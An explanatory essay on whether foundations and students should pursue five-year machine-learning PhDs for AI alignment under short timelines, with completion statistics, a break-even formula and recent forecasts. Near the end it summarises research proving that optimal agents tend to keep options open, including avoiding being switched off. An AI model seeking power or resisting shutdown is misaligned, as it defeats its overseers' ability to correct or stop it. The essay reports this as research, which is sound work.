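# Whether funding five-year PhDs makes sense for AI alignment under short timelines

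## What is being decided, and who decides it?

A PhD in machine learning takes about five years, so a student who applies in December 2026 will start in autumn 2027 and graduate around 2032. Charitable foundations and public research councils fund some of these degrees, and some of the foundations do so to get more people working on AI alignment. Some forecasters expect AI to take over most research work before 2032. A student, a careers adviser and a funder can each ask whether the degree still makes sense, and they can reach different answers without any of them being mistaken.

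Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to aim at what their builders and users want. Many writers use the broader term "AI safety", which also covers people misusing AI. *AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes most alignment research as falling between experiments on current models, such as deliberately producing a deceptive model to study it, and mathematical work on systems that nobody has built yet. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. A few dozen doctorates would have been a noticeable addition then, though the field has grown since.

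An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI able to change civilisation, such as by replacing most human research labour. People often quote a single year, which leaves out most of what matters for a five-year decision. For example, someone might put a 30% chance on arrival before 2030 and a 55% chance before 2035 (invented numbers). On that timeline, the chance that transformative AI arrives before our student graduates is between 30% and 55%. If it arrives later, the student would already have the degree and could use it.

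### From application to thesis

The December date comes from the admissions calendar. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, by a safety researcher who had applied the year before, explains that many departments close applications on 15 December, and some a couple of weeks earlier, for a start the following September. It covered entry in autumn 2025, and departments set their own dates, so a 2026 applicant has to look them up. The applicant needs three letters of reference, a statement of purpose that names professors they would like to work with, and about $80 per application. Applying takes at least a few days, or a few weeks for someone who applies carefully to many places.

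80,000 Hours estimates that applicants to a top-20 machine learning programme need something like a first-author paper at a workshop (a small meeting attached to a conference) and a third-author paper at a major conference. Building that record can take a year or two as a research assistant before the PhD starts. Someone who decides in late 2026 to pursue an alignment PhD, and has no papers yet, would therefore probably graduate in 2033 or 2034.

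Competition is stiff. CRA, the Computing Research Association, surveys North American computing departments every year, and for 2025 it counted 47,267 doctoral applications and 5,955 offers, or about one offer for every eight applications. (The two counts come from slightly different sets of departments, and most people apply to several, so a given person's odds of getting in somewhere are better than that.)

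In the US, PhD students spend the first year or two taking courses and doing early research, leading to a qualifying exam. British programmes have less coursework, and the early assessment is a review of the student's research. One UK department's milestone list, *Assessment and Progression*, schedules an interim review at six months, a written report at nine months and an oral examination on the report before the end of the first year.

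The student works throughout with a supervisor, usually a professor, and at first mostly carries out other people's ideas. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, an essay by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan that mainly gives the AI researcher Adam Gleave's opinion, recommends that students first learn to carry out research from whoever has time to give detailed feedback, perhaps a post-doc or a senior student, and switch to independent projects after the first year or two. Those projects become conference papers, which other researchers review before publication. The thesis is often based on these papers, and the student defends it before examiners.

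### How long it takes in practice

The best official figure for how long an American computer science PhD takes comes from *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency. The 1,772 people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, or 6.8 years from the start of any graduate study. A student who starts a doctoral programme in September 2027 and moves at the median pace finishes in the spring or summer of 2033, a year later than a five-year PhD would end.

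British funders plan for shorter PhDs. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, bases its funding on at least three and a half years of full-time study per student (UKRI, 2024). It expects students to submit the thesis within the funded period, according to the University of Sheffield's *Information for UKRI scholarship holders*. Many students take longer. In a 2021 survey of 74 institutions, reported in Smith McGloin and Wynne's *Structures and Strategy in Doctoral Education in the UK and Ireland*, 44.1% gave an average completion time of three to four years and 51.5% gave four to five. A student starting in autumn 2027 would therefore have funding until at least spring 2031 and, at about half of institutions, would typically finish between autumn 2031 and autumn 2032.

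The length of a doctorate varies more on the continent. In 2025, the council for doctoral education of the European University Association, EUA-CDE, asked 217 universities how long their graduates take on average to complete a full-time doctorate. Of these, 40% answered three to four years (down from 51% in 2017/18), 28% four and a half, and 26% five or more. The German average is 5.1 years, according to a 2025 federal report on early-career researchers, quoted in the University of Potsdam staff council's opinion on minimum contract lengths, *Stellungnahme des Personalrats zu Mindestvertragslaufzeiten* (2025). Dutch students also averaged about five years, and only 14% finished within the four years of a regular contract, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Rotterdam PhD students take year longer than counterparts in Utrecht* (2018). Erasmus Magazine's *PhD students Erasmus University little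 slower than average* attributes part of the overrun to students who work part-time or wait months for a defence date.

Five years is a fair round number, though a little short for American computer science and a little long for Britain. The European figures cover all subjects. European students also usually arrive with a master's degree, so the gap between the systems is smaller when counted from the end of the bachelor's.

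All of these numbers describe people who finished. An earlier EUA survey of 311 institutions found that 34% of candidates had not completed a thesis within six years, and Times Higher Education's *Third of PhD students in Europe ‘fail to complete in six years’* adds that many of them had probably dropped out. England's funding council projected that 72.9% of the students who began full-time doctorates in 2010–11 would have a degree after seven years, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD completion rates, 2013* (2013). Dropout figures are hard to interpret in this field because they don't distinguish a student who leaves in year three for a good job on a safety team from one who leaves because the supervisor was useless.

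### Leads, contributors and the other ways in

The purpose of a five-year PhD depends on the job it leads to. As Gleave and colleagues use the term, a research lead generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. A research contributor carries out research that someone else directs, typically as a research engineer who writes the training code, runs the experiments and makes them work at scale. 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction and says that the vast majority of research leads have PhDs, but adds that people do move up from contributor roles and that the boundary is blurring at some large companies.

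Gleave and colleagues also estimate that becoming a research lead takes around five years, and they don't tie that estimate to doing a PhD. If they are right, someone who wants to lead research can't avoid most of the delay by skipping the PhD. The alternatives mainly save time for people who would be content, or more useful, as contributors. How well each route trains leads is a separate, disputed question.

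The shortest alternative is a fellowship, a mentored research programme outside any degree that lasts from a few weeks to about a year. The best-known example in alignment is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs participants with established researchers. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is similar but closer to an intensive engineering course. Fellowships and PhDs compete for funding, but people often do one after the other. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* is aimed mostly at people who have just finished MATS or ARENA and don't have a firm plan for what comes next.

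Another option is a job at a large AI company (80,000 Hours names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the top three) or a non-profit such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research or METR, all of which employ safety researchers and engineers. Someone with the right skills can sometimes enter quickly. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough test that Google DeepMind's safety team once offered for research engineers, which is that anyone who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours is probably worth an interview. Employees get colleagues, computing power and a salary, but work mostly on an agenda that someone else has set. A PhD often leads to the same sector a few years later. Among new American computing PhDs whose employment CRA could trace, 61.4% went to industry in 2025.

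Independent researchers work on their own questions without an employer or university, usually on a time-limited grant or savings. They can start immediately and choose any topic. But nobody is obliged to give them feedback, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that most people need at least an hour of mentorship every other week, which is hard to arrange outside an institution. Funding is also unreliable, and *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* describes independent grants as much harder to get than they used to be.

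### Student, adviser, funder

The student chooses among particular offers. One may be a PhD place with a named supervisor who works on interpretability, another a job at a non-profit in London, and the student can visit both and ask people there hard questions. Gleave and colleagues think the best option in one track usually beats the typical option in another, so an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD in a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety. The student also weighs salary, visas and mental health. The student can decide in stages. Applying in December 2026 takes a few days of work and keeps the option open until autumn 2027, when circumstances may have changed, and a student who enrols can leave fairly easily.

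An adviser speaking to thousands of people can't know what offers each one holds, and so ends up recommending a default. 80,000 Hours holds that the choice does not depend much on timelines, because personal fit makes more difference than delay, uncertainty about dates lowers the expected harm from waiting, students do useful work during the degree, and they can drop out if the evidence changes. Gleave and colleagues also make the PhD the default for would-be research leads, but they give timelines much more weight. They find a PhD unattractive for someone who thinks transformative AI is likely within five years, and a much stronger option on a ten-year view. The two sources differ partly because of audience. Gleave wrote for a community that, in his experience, undervalued PhDs, so his advice pushes in their favor. He might sensibly say something else to computer science undergraduates who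 all assume they will do a doctorate.

A funder divides a budget among many people, and most of the confusion in this debate comes from applying the student's reasons to the funder. The 80,000 Hours point about fit, for example, is a strong argument for one person comparing their own options. But if a foundation pays for forty PhDs starting in autumn 2027, good and bad matches between students and supervisors will partly cancel out, and a good selection panel can improve the average. A wrong guess about timing affects all forty at once, because if transformative AI arrives in the middle of 2030, they will all be at the end of their third year. The funder can reduce this risk by putting half the money into PhDs and half into fellowships, which a student can't do because nobody can do half a PhD and half a job and get the full value of both.

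The other difference is that a funder, unlike a student, needs to consider additionality, meaning what happens only because of the grant. A funder that ignores it can spend a great deal and change little, because universities and governments already pay for most doctoral training. NCSES records that 87.3% of the 2024 computer science graduates had received tuition remission. In the European survey, 80% of universities listed their own funds among the most important sources for doctoral candidates and 71% listed the national funding agency, compared with 6% for non-profit institutions.

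A PhD can be the right choice for every applicant even when funding more PhDs is the wrong choice for a foundation. Suppose ten people apply for funding, all of whom would be right to do an alignment PhD, and eight already hold offers that cover tuition and a stipend. If the foundation pays for all ten, it gets two additional doctorates. The other eight students gain something smaller, perhaps more freedom to choose a topic. That freedom may be valuable, because a student on a professor's project money often has to work on the professor's project. But if a fellowship programme has mentors with free time and no money for participants, the foundation could easily do better by funding that instead.

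A foundation may be right to expand its PhD grants in the same year that an excellent engineer with an offer from a company's safety team should probably turn down a doctoral place. A professor who works on alignment may have time for two more students but no stipends for them, and the two people who would come might otherwise be doing independent research alone. The foundation may also reasonably fund PhDs to give the field more professors, who need the degree, because a field without professors has few people to supervise and teach the next group. An individual student has little reason to do a PhD for that purpose.

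A grant may add a PhD place or only change who fills an existing one. CRA's figures for a fixed group of departments show international doctoral applications rising from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, while new computer science enrolments fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. If those departments cut places because they were short of money, outside grants would restore some of them. If professors had no time for more students, a grant would mostly move an alignment applicant ahead of someone else, which might still be worth funding but would achieve less per dollar. CRA's enrolment counts fit either explanation, so a funder has to ask the departments which one applies.

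Public funders such as UKRI face a different choice because they support doctorates across many fields. Money that UKRI doesn't spend on an alignment PhD will mostly go to a PhD in another subject, and rarely to a three-month fellowship. Even a correct argument that fellowships beat PhDs may therefore give a research council no reason to change what it funds.

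## How much impact does a five-year delay cost?

A foundation choosing between doctorates and fellowships needs to know how much impact it loses by waiting until about 2032 for a trained researcher. Most of the loss comes from scenarios in which transformative AI arrives before the graduate's work can help. Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, estimated this loss in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). The comments under his post include several of the best objections to his method.

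### Lawsen's calculation

Lawsen started from a Metaculus question about when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) would arrive. Metaculus is a website that pools many people's forecasts. The median answer was July 2027. Readers tend to mistake a median for a prediction, so he read the rest of the distribution off the graph. The forecasters gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027 and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050.

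The forecasters gave a 9% chance that a good enough system already existed, which left 91% for the future. They put 41% on dates after January 2029, six years from when he was writing. By his calculation, someone who delayed their career by six years would therefore still be in time in 41 cases out of 91, or 45%. For the delay to be worthwhile, their later work would have to be at least 91/41, or about 2.2, times as valuable as it would have been without the delay, a figure called the break-even multiplier.

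Lawsen gave reasons to think the delay loses less impact than the calculation suggests. The calculation treats all work after AGI as useless, which he thought very unlikely, and treats the student as idle for six years, which he called badly wrong. He also warned against taking the Metaculus figures at face value, because nobody can forecast this kind of thing reliably. He advised using a flatter distribution than the one on the graph. That adds some probability to late dates, which favours the PhD, though he conceded it may also add some to very early dates.

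The forecast he used is out of date. January 2029 was six years away when he wrote and is now a little over two, and forecasters have since revised their estimates several times. His method still works with newer numbers.

Lawsen concluded, as 80,000 Hours does, that personal fit matters more than timelines. A commenter agreed that fit is important, but not that timelines matter so little. The commenter argued that if timelines shorten, the best number of PhDs for the whole community goes down, so the bar for personal fit should go up. Lawsen replied that deciding centrally what fraction of people should do what is usually a poor way to allocate talent. An adviser can take that position, but a foundation with a fixed budget can't, because any budget it sets for PhDs is a decision about that fraction.

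### A general formula

To be useful to a funder, the calculation needs to change so that it works for any timeline and counts research the student does during the degree.

Let S be the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by graduation. Let v be the value of a year's work during the PhD divided by the value of a year in the job or fellowship the person would otherwise have taken. Let m be the same ratio for a year's work after the PhD. Assume that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and ignore retirement.

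The last assumption keeps the algebra short. If the yearly chance never changes, the expected number of useful working years still ahead is the same in 2032 as it is today, provided that transformative AI hasn't arrived in between. Call that number T. Someone who starts work now can expect T years of useful work, worth T in total. A student has a chance S of reaching graduation in time and then expects another T years, so S × T of the expected years fall after the PhD. The remaining (1 − S) × T fall during it. The PhD path is therefore worth v(1 − S)T + mST. Setting this equal to T and solving for m gives the break-even multiplier:

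m = (1 − v(1 − S)) / S

The same expression equals v + (1 − v)/S, which is easier to work out in your head. When v = 0, it reduces to Lawsen's 1/S. When v = 1, the multiplier is 1 whatever the timeline, because a student who does equally good work during the degree loses no impact.

| Median arrival of transformative AI | Chance it has not arrived after five years (S) | Break-even multiplier if v = 0 | Break-even multiplier if v = 0.5 |
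|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 25% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

A multiplier of 1.5 means that the graduate's work in 2032 has to be 50% more valuable than the work the same person would be doing that year after five years in a job. It's easy to imagine a PhD graduate beating a new engineer by that much, but harder to imagine one beating an engineer who has spent five years on a good team.

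The table supports the claim in Lawsen's title for long timelines but undermines it for short ones. Shortening the median from 25 years to 20 raises the multiplier only from 1.15 to 1.19 (with v = 0), and a slightly better supervisor would matter much more than that difference. Shortening it from five years to two and a half doubles the multiplier. A commenter on Lawsen's post made the same point, saying that what matters is the probability someone puts on less than ten years.

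Giving students credit for their research matters about as much as the timeline. If v rises from 0 to 0.5, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.5 on a five-year median, and from 4 to 2.5 on a 2.5-year median. The value of v depends on what students publish before they graduate, which the next section covers. But v and S probably aren't independent. Lawsen notes that people with short timelines tend to think something like today's best systems will scale up to AGI, and that it's harder to work on the best systems at a university than at a company. Someone with a 2.5-year median should therefore probably use a lower v as well as a lower S.

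The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Work after transformative AI may still have value.** If so, the multiplier falls.
- **The real delay is often longer than five years.** At the 5.7 years that American computer science students typically take, the multiplier on a five-year median goes from 2 to 2.2 (with v = 0).
- **A student can leave early.** Lawsen points out that it's easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one. He adds that if the evidence that changes your mind is AGI itself, you'll be too late to switch.
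- **The yearly chance may not be constant.** Suppose someone puts a 50% chance on arrival spread evenly over the next five years, and otherwise expects a quiet forty-year career. The formula gives a multiplier of 2. Counting the expected working years directly gives 1.2, because most of those years lie in the scenario where nothing happens for decades.

The answer in the last case depends on whether alignment work in year thirty is worth as much as in year one. If it is, a long tail of late arrival dates means that delay loses little impact. If the goal is to be ready whenever transformative AI arrives, each scenario should count once, however many years it contains, and 1/S is about right.

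### What current forecasts imply

Forecasters currently disagree enough to move the answer a long way, and they are often forecasting different things.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the short end of the range, and its forecasts have moved earlier with each update this year. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put his median at November 2027, with a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030. Eli Lifland's median was later, at January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until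 October 2070 or later. Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of arrival by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, having lowered both figures from the group's model because he thought it was too confident.

The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), is much more dramatic. It forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The main reason was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is now progressing at roughly double its past pace, though it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and guessed that AI accounts for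 perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is less convinced. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter and messier tasks than the benchmarks do. Between June and October, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the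 time grew much more slowly than forecasts like *AI 2027* imply. But the METR estimate is about Anthropic, and Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published the same detail, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) argues that the most important fact about timelines is how much well-informed people disagree about them, and that each of us should therefore hold a wide distribution. Ord quotes Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Its most likely year was 2028 and its median was 2030, but the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by presidential term: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. That leaves 37% after January 2033, when a student starting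 in autumn 2027 would have just finished.

Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, and he gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Our student will graduate a little more than six years after he wrote, so a reasonable reading is about a one in four chance that it arrives before then. Ord also reports that the average Metaculus forecast shortened from about 50 years to about five in the space of five years, and that its distribution remains very broad. Among longer forecasts, he quotes Ege Erdil, co-founder of the forecasting group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

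The table below assumes a constant yearly chance over five years for Metaculus and Erdil, because only an average or a median is available for them. The other rows use the forecasters' own percentages.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Chance it has not arrived by graduation | Multiplier, v = 0 | Multiplier, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | under 10% | over 10 | over 5.5 |
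| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 20–40% | 2.5–5 | 1.8–3 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | at most 35–65% | at least 1.5–2.9 | at least 1.3–1.9 |
| Kokotajlo, quoted by Ord in March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 37% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Metaculus average, quoted by Ord | AGI | about 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | about 75% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
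| Erdil, quoted by Ord | Full automation of remote work | about 83% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The Automated Coder rows probably overstate how much impact a PhD loses, because alignment research could still be useful for months or years after AI can replace programmers. The November row understates the loss, because it only includes the risk up to the end of 2027. If the chance of arrival between 2028 and graduation is another 50% (an invented figure), S falls to 18–33% and the multiplier rises to 3.1–5.7, or 2.0–3.4 with v = 0.5.

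Since August, AI Futures has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A funder's S has to include the chance of a slowdown. If S is 25% without one, and there's a 30% chance that governments or companies hold AI back until after 2032, then the funder's S is 30% plus a quarter of the remaining 70%, or 47.5%, and the multiplier falls from 4 to 2.1. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The more likely a funder thinks they are to succeed, the stronger the case for PhD grants.

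A funder who can't decide between forecasters should average their probabilities, not their multipliers. Weighting Ord's 75% and another forecaster's 25% equally gives S = 50% and a multiplier of 2. Averaging the two multipliers (1.3 and 4) would give 2.7, which is too high because the person's later work happens mostly in the scenarios where Ord is right. With v = 0.5, the multiplier needed under the averaged forecast is 1.5. A good PhD might well achieve that, but a mediocre one probably wouldn't.

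### Is a year of work now worth more than a year later?

The formula gives a year of alignment work the same value in 2028 as in 2036, if both come in time. A commenter on Lawsen's post thought this understated the urgency by a lot. They guessed that the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year, and that growth would still be 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. In a growing field each person makes up a smaller share of the effort every year, so doing a year of community-building work one year earlier makes it roughly 10–20% more valuable. Over ten years this compounds to a factor of between 3 and 10. A commenter on a different post similarly wrote that being one of 300 researchers seems more useful than being one of 1,500.

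The formula can account for this by treating work that loses 10% of its value with each year of growth as having an extra chance of coming too late, which divides S by 1.1 to the fifth power, or 1.6. With a ten-year median timeline, the multiplier rises from 1.4 to 2.3, or from 1.2 to 1.6 if v = 0.5. At 20% growth, it rises to 3.5 and 2.3 respectively. This effect can therefore be larger than that of timelines, and it applies even to someone who agrees with Ord.

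Lawsen's best reply is that a PhD doesn't delay a whole career by five years, whereas delaying community building means doing the same work later. A PhD student gives up the first five years in a job, when most people are still learning and produce the least, and by year six would be doing senior work on either path. Suppose a junior's output in those years is worth half of what it will be worth later. On a five-year median with v = 0.5, the multiplier then falls from 1.5 to 1.25. With 10% growth and a ten-year median as well, it is about 1.3, close to the 1.2 in the original table. So the two corrections nearly cancel out under moderate assumptions, but not at 20% growth.

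He also replied that people working shortly before AGI will know much better what it looks like, so their research should be better targeted. And if growth comes mainly from junior people who need direction, as he says it historically has, research leads may become more useful as the field grows. The commenter conceded that work might become more valuable closer to AGI for reasons like these. I would put most weight on the point about leads, because it bears directly on why anyone would fund a PhD. A funder who only wants more people to carry out research has little reason to wait for them to finish one.

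The same commenter argued that some research steps have to happen one after another, so a hundred people working for one year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. If that's right, results that others can build on are especially valuable now. But other researchers rarely need a new entrant's early papers before they can proceed. Training also has serial steps. If it takes about five years to become a research lead, as Gleave and colleagues estimate, a foundation that discovers in 2032 that the field needs more leads can't get them by 2033, however much it spends.

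### Leverage in short-timeline scenarios

A related argument is that a funder should act as if timelines were shorter than it believes. If transformative AI comes soon, few people will have had the chance to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more. It's also easier to do useful work on systems that resemble today's, and society will be less prepared if timelines are short. The commenter on Lawsen's post suggests that someone who assigns a third of their probability to timelines under ten years, a third to medium timelines and a third to longer ones might want to put 70% of their effort into short timelines and 15% into each of the others.

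In Lawsen's simple version, a career counts once if it starts in time. If what happens in the early-arrival scenarios matters three times as much (again an invented figure), his multiplier rises from 2.2 to 4.7, and the multiplier on Ord's timeline rises from 1.3 to 2.0. The effect is large, and how much more the early scenarios matter is mostly a matter of judgement.

People who think we're almost certain to fail if transformative AI comes in the next two or three years may conclude the opposite, that extra effort changes more in longer scenarios, where there's time for it to work. So two funders with identical timelines can reasonably weight short and long scenarios differently, depending on how hopeless they think the short ones are.

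Who would do the short-timeline work also matters. A well-known post from early 2023, *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, observes that many newcomers drop everything to work on agendas that could pay off quickly, but lack the research experience to contribute much. Commenters replied that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though most of them had a background in machine learning. One thought that aspiring researchers underestimate how much they could do through governance or outreach if timelines are short. I find the post more persuasive for a 22-year-old with no papers, and the replies more persuasive for an experienced engineer.

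Ord thinks a book takes about five years from planning to real influence. With a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected. He also lists completing a PhD and training promising students as slow projects. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for timelines. Ord accepts that direct work is more neglected now, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of arriving too late. He strongly recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are in effect betting on it.

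That guess depends on his own timeline. Under the Kokotajlo distribution he quotes, which has a median of 2030, a five-year book begun in early 2026 would keep only about half its value. But his more general point still holds. As he says, someone's best option is often several times better than their second best, and a project three times better than the alternative is still better after losing half its value.

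### "Within ten years" is not "in ten years"

Much of the advice people hear is simpler than this. Gleave and colleagues, for example, think training as a research lead looks much better on a ten-year horizon than on a five-year one, since with ten years "you would still have around 5 years to contribute".

A commenter objected that this only works if transformative AI arrives *in* about ten years. If it arrives *within* ten years, it could come in nine years or in one, and (depending on the distribution) people should start research as soon as possible. The objection is correct as far as it goes, but the phrase has at least three meanings, and they give very different multipliers:

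- **It arrives exactly ten years from now.** A student gets five useful years after the PhD instead of ten, so the multiplier is 2, or 1.5 with v = 0.5.
- **It certainly arrives in the next ten years, and every date is equally likely.** Someone who starts work now can expect five useful years, and a student can expect only 1.25 after graduating. The multiplier is 4, or 2.5 with v = 0.5.
- **There's an even chance that it arrives in the next ten years, and the yearly chance never changes.** This is the bottom row of the first table, with a multiplier of 1.4, or 1.2 with v = 0.5.

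The commenter's warning applies to the second meaning. But the commenter also described a ten-year half-life, which is the third meaning, and under that one the PhD looks better than in Gleave's own version. Uncertainty hurts a slow project when it adds only early dates, but helps when it adds late ones too. Almost all of the published distributions have a long tail of late dates.

Another reader replied that research doesn't need to be useful in every possible scenario. If a PhD makes someone's research three times better, which is plausible when a few researchers produce most of the value, it may be worth doing that research for half the time. A factor of three is enough to make up for the delay in the first and third cases above, but in the second it's enough only if the student does useful work during the PhD. The argument depends mostly on this factor, and nobody in the exchange offered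 evidence for it.

People also usually apply the five-year half of Gleave's contrast too starkly. A median timeline of five years leaves a 50% chance that a student who starts a five-year PhD now will graduate before transformative AI arrives. Someone certain that it will arrive in exactly five years should not start one unless the research during the PhD is worth more than the job they would otherwise take, but hardly anyone is that certain.

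### Choosing the plan with the highest weighted impact

The post on aspiring researchers offers a procedure for people who find it hard to weigh all this at once. They estimate the probability that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042. For each year, they write down what they would do if they were certain of it, and how much that plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They then multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its year and work towards the plan with the highest score. "Argmax" in the title means the option with the highest score, and the "~" means that some blending is allowed, for instance by someone who wants at least a little impact in every scenario. The post also warns against adjusting the probabilities to fit a plan one already likes.

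The dates are out of date, since 2027 is now next year. (Even at the time a commenter with shorter timelines proposed 2024, 2026 and 2028.) There's a more serious problem in the scoring. A plan made for one year also achieves something in the others, and the procedure as written ignores it. Here is an example with invented numbers, for someone who is choosing between a fellowship followed by a job and a PhD followed by a career as a research lead:

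| Plan | Impact if AGI arrives in 2028 (30%) | Impact if 2033 (30%) | Impact if 2045 (40%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, then a job | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6.4 |
| PhD, then research lead | 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 6.05 |

This person would choose the job if certain of 2028 or 2033, and the PhD if certain of 2045. Under the procedure as written, the job scores 0.6 for 2028 and 1.8 for 2033, and the PhD scores 4.4 for 2045, so the PhD wins easily. If each plan gets credit for all three scenarios, the job wins narrowly. Raising the PhD's impact in 2045 from 11 to 12 then makes the PhD win, by an even smaller margin. The exercise is still worth doing, mainly because it makes people write down what they would achieve in each case. But they should fill in every cell and shouldn't trust a narrow win.

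Another comment under the post points out that plans differ in how much you learn from them. If you pretend to be certain of a date, there's no value in finding out whether you're wrong, so the procedure undervalues plans that test your fit for research or tell you more about the pace of AI. A short fellowship teaches you quite a lot, and so does applying for PhDs while working. Some people use a rule of thumb from the mathematics of search and spend about 37% of the available time exploring before committing. One commenter tried this with a 15-year median and got five or six years, but couldn't decide when the exploring had started. Counting an earlier software job left about three years, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one.

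The post suggests considering whether the field would do something predictably wrong if everybody followed the procedure. This check matters more for a foundation than for an individual, because a foundation is choosing for a group. A commenter worried that if everyone chose a PhD, the community would produce less research in the meantime, giving machine learning researchers outside it less to engage with. The fortieth PhD is also worth less than the first, since the best students and supervisors are taken first. A foundation whose applicants would each narrowly favour a PhD should therefore still fund some fellowships, and stop adding PhD grants when the next student's expected multiplier falls below break-even.

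## Can a doctoral student do useful alignment research before graduating?

The break-even multiplier depends heavily on v, the value of a year's work during the PhD relative to the alternative. Lawsen thinks students' work is quite valuable, because he sees a PhD as more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school. His two examples are a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his PhD and Alex Turner's thesis. Both are well-known successes, so although they are good evidence that a student can do useful research, they are weak evidence that most do.

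### Work that students have led

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find out what a language model knows when its answers can't be trusted. A model that learns by imitating people copies their mistakes, and one that learns from people's ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect. So they looked instead at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations for both. Then they trained a probe, a very small classifier, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true. They didn't tell the probe which answers were correct, and trained it only to make the two probabilities add up to about 1 and to avoid giving 50% for both.

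Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers. But the "yes" and "no" versions of a question differ in more than their truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that many other features satisfy the conditions the probe is trained to satisfy, so it may pick up whichever one is most prominent.

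Burns later joined Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which tested a much more ambitious version of his idea. The researchers had a model search for labels that were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another, then trained the model on them. This worked as well as training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematics. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels (better on chat and safety, worse on maths and coding). The method still failed when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because the model had no reason to think such poems were better. Wen and colleagues describe the 2022 experiments as toy settings. The student's idea had a serious flaw, and it took two and a half years and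 a company's resources to show that something like it could work on a commercial model.

Turner's work is mathematical and needed almost no computing power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which he wrote with co-authors, studies simplified problems in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. It proves that in many of these problems, the best policy for most possible goals keeps the agent's options open. This includes avoiding being switched off, since a switched-off agent has no options left. The proof made precise an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made informally. But it covers only agents that pursue their goals perfectly, which trained systems may not do, and it is hard to name a company that trains its models differently because of it.

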